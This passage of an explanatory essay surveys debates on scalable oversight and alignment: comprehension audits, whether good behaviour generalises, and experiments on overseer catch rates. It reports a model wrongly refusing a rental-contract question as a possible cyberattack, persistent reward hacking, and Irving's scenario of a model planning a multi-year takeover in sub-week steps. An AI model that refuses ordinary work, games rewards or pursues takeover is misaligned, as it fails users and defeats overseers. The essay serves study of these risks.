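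They also discuss giving people less to read. An agent could pick out the few most important papers, but people would then be relying on the agent's choice. Alternatively, agents could run a few new experiments designed to capture what a large body of research had found. Researchers could score these experiments by how well another agent predicts the original conclusions from them alone. People would then have little enough work to check properly, provided they could still understand it.

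### Whether people still understand the work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test whether people can explain the research they are responsible for without help from AI. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and the people responsible would explain it much as a student defends a thesis. They would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, and to know the results well.

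If they fail, they stop that research, and any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything. Other proposals for pausing AI development depend on what a model can do or how much computing power it uses. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that commits a developer in advance to stopping when its staff no longer understand their own work.

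The need for such a check is growing. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026. On Anthropic's scale, "leading" means that a person supervises, corrects and approves the work, which they can do without understanding it.

Passing an audit would not show that a model is safe. The auditors expect people to explain a model's behavior only as far as the industry as a whole understands it, and a wrong goal would lie in the part that no one understands. The audit would be useful mainly as a warning. If AI systems began to produce research that no person could explain, the people responsible would start to fail the audit, and under the rules they would have to stop. A developer could then learn that human review had become a formality before relying on it to approve a superintelligent system.

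### Whether good behaviour carries over

Some researchers think oversight will have less to do because AI systems will mostly behave well. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he expects current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The researcher Quintin Pope told the podcast host Liron Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved".

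The case for optimism is that models have become better behaved as they have become more capable. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes this trend across several measures, including how well models follow their developers' written rules. If the trend continues, each generation could help train and check a successor that is only slightly more capable. But the same post says the improvement has not kept pace with the higher stakes.

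Irving told 80,000 Hours that in about 2018 Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, made a version of the optimistic argument, expecting a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expects a shift around the human level, when people can no longer judge what they are rewarding.

He also distrusts generalisation because of his experience with Sparrow, whose good behaviour did not extend to poetry. The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that Sparrow was a weak model and that a better one would not make this mistake. Irving replied that when he recently asked Claude Fable about the rental contract for his home, it refused to help, apparently because it classified his question as a possible cyberattack. He accepts that generalisation probably improves with capability, but thinks developers rely on it too much.

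A mistaken refusal is a minor fault, and one anecdote does not disprove a trend. Irving's better evidence is reward hacking, which persists in models that people use every day even though developers have tried hard to remove it. If developers cannot fully fix a fault they know about and can measure, the good average behaviour of current models is less reassuring.

80,000 Hours also asked Irving about an argument from Rohin Shah, his former colleague at DeepMind. Shah argues that developers mostly train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for a model to benefit from taking over the world, so models will not learn to attempt it. Irving disagrees because a model could spend a week writing a plan that covers several years, then carry it out in steps that each take less than a week. Good behaviour on short tasks would not show what a model would do once it could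 combine many of them.

Irving does have some hope. Models learn from human writing which traits tend to go together, and training one trait can change others. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to praise dictators. OpenAI has found that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread in the same way. If a model is close enough to being good, it might help produce training data that makes its successors better, so that small errors shrink over time. Irving calls such a state a basin of attraction, like a valley where a ball rolls back to the bottom after a small push.

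There may also be bad basins, and nobody knows how close to good a model has to be. A perfectly good superintelligent system could presumably supervise the training of every weaker model that led up to it, but developers have to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Irving says nobody has a strong argument that this will work, but doesn't claim that it will fail.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is seriously worried about later ones, because the problems solved so far are the kind people can detect and evaluate. Borrowing a comparison from his colleague Chris Olah, he says alignment might be about as hard as building a steam engine, or as hard as the Apollo programme. He argues that success with detectable faults has done little to rule out the harder case.

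Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel (2026), in the summary of the November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves, which is the plan Bowkis and colleagues warn about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as putting the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

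Even if each approach will probably fail, the chance that at least one works may be high. If four approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were independent, the chance that all four would fail would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If they all failed for the same reason, it would be 60%. Much of the disagreement about how worried to be is over how likely the approaches are to fail together.

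Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper on AI systems that trust their successors, is the most pessimistic of these researchers. In August 2026 he debated scalable oversight with Irving at a conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), he began by saying that aligning superintelligence is probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that a superintelligent system is very likely to pursue goals, and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. It predicts human extinction if anyone builds such a system with methods like today's.

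This is a stronger claim than Irving's, because he thinks current evidence leaves the outcome open, whereas they think the likely outcome is already clear. Neither position follows from the experiments on oversight alone. Low catch rates in a game do not show that a system will have bad goals, and even if current models behave well, people might not notice bad goals in a later one.

### What researchers could measure

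Experiments could settle some of these factual disagreements now. Researchers could repeat the four games with newer models to find out whether overseers are falling behind. If the lines Engels and colleagues fitted to models from 2025 and earlier predicted the new results, there would be more reason to trust the lines over a somewhat larger gap. If they did not, there would be very little reason to trust the percentages for a 400-point gap.

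Researchers could also measure the overlap between overseers by planting the same faults for several of them to find and counting how many escape them all. This would show whether a person, a monitor that reads written reasoning and a probe of a model's activations really catch different faults. As in any auditing game, the count would cover only planted faults.

Optimists and sceptics could test whether better models generalise better by deliberately recreating the accident with Sparrow. They could train models of increasing ability to behave well in one area, test them in a very different one, and see whether the gap in behaviour shrinks as ability increases. More ambitiously, Irving suggests saving perhaps a thousand copies of a small model at different points in its training and mapping where its path could branch towards good or bad behaviour. The map might show when a small change in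 training has large effects, but it would still be uncertain whether a far larger model has the same branches.

Irving's expected shift at the human level is harder to test, but formal mathematics may allow a partial test, because a proof checker can establish whether an argument is correct even if no person can follow it. Researchers could have AI systems defend true and false claims about very difficult proofs, let people judge, and compare the verdicts with the checker's. If people's accuracy dropped suddenly once the proofs became too hard for experts, that would support Irving. If accuracy declined gradually, or if debate kept it high, the case for extending today's results would be stronger.

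An experiment of this kind would show only whether people can still judge a superhuman argument, not what the system's goals are. To learn how a superintelligent system behaves when it has the power to do serious harm, someone would have to give it that power. People would first have to decide how much confidence is enough to do so, and they could disagree about that even if they agreed on every measurement.
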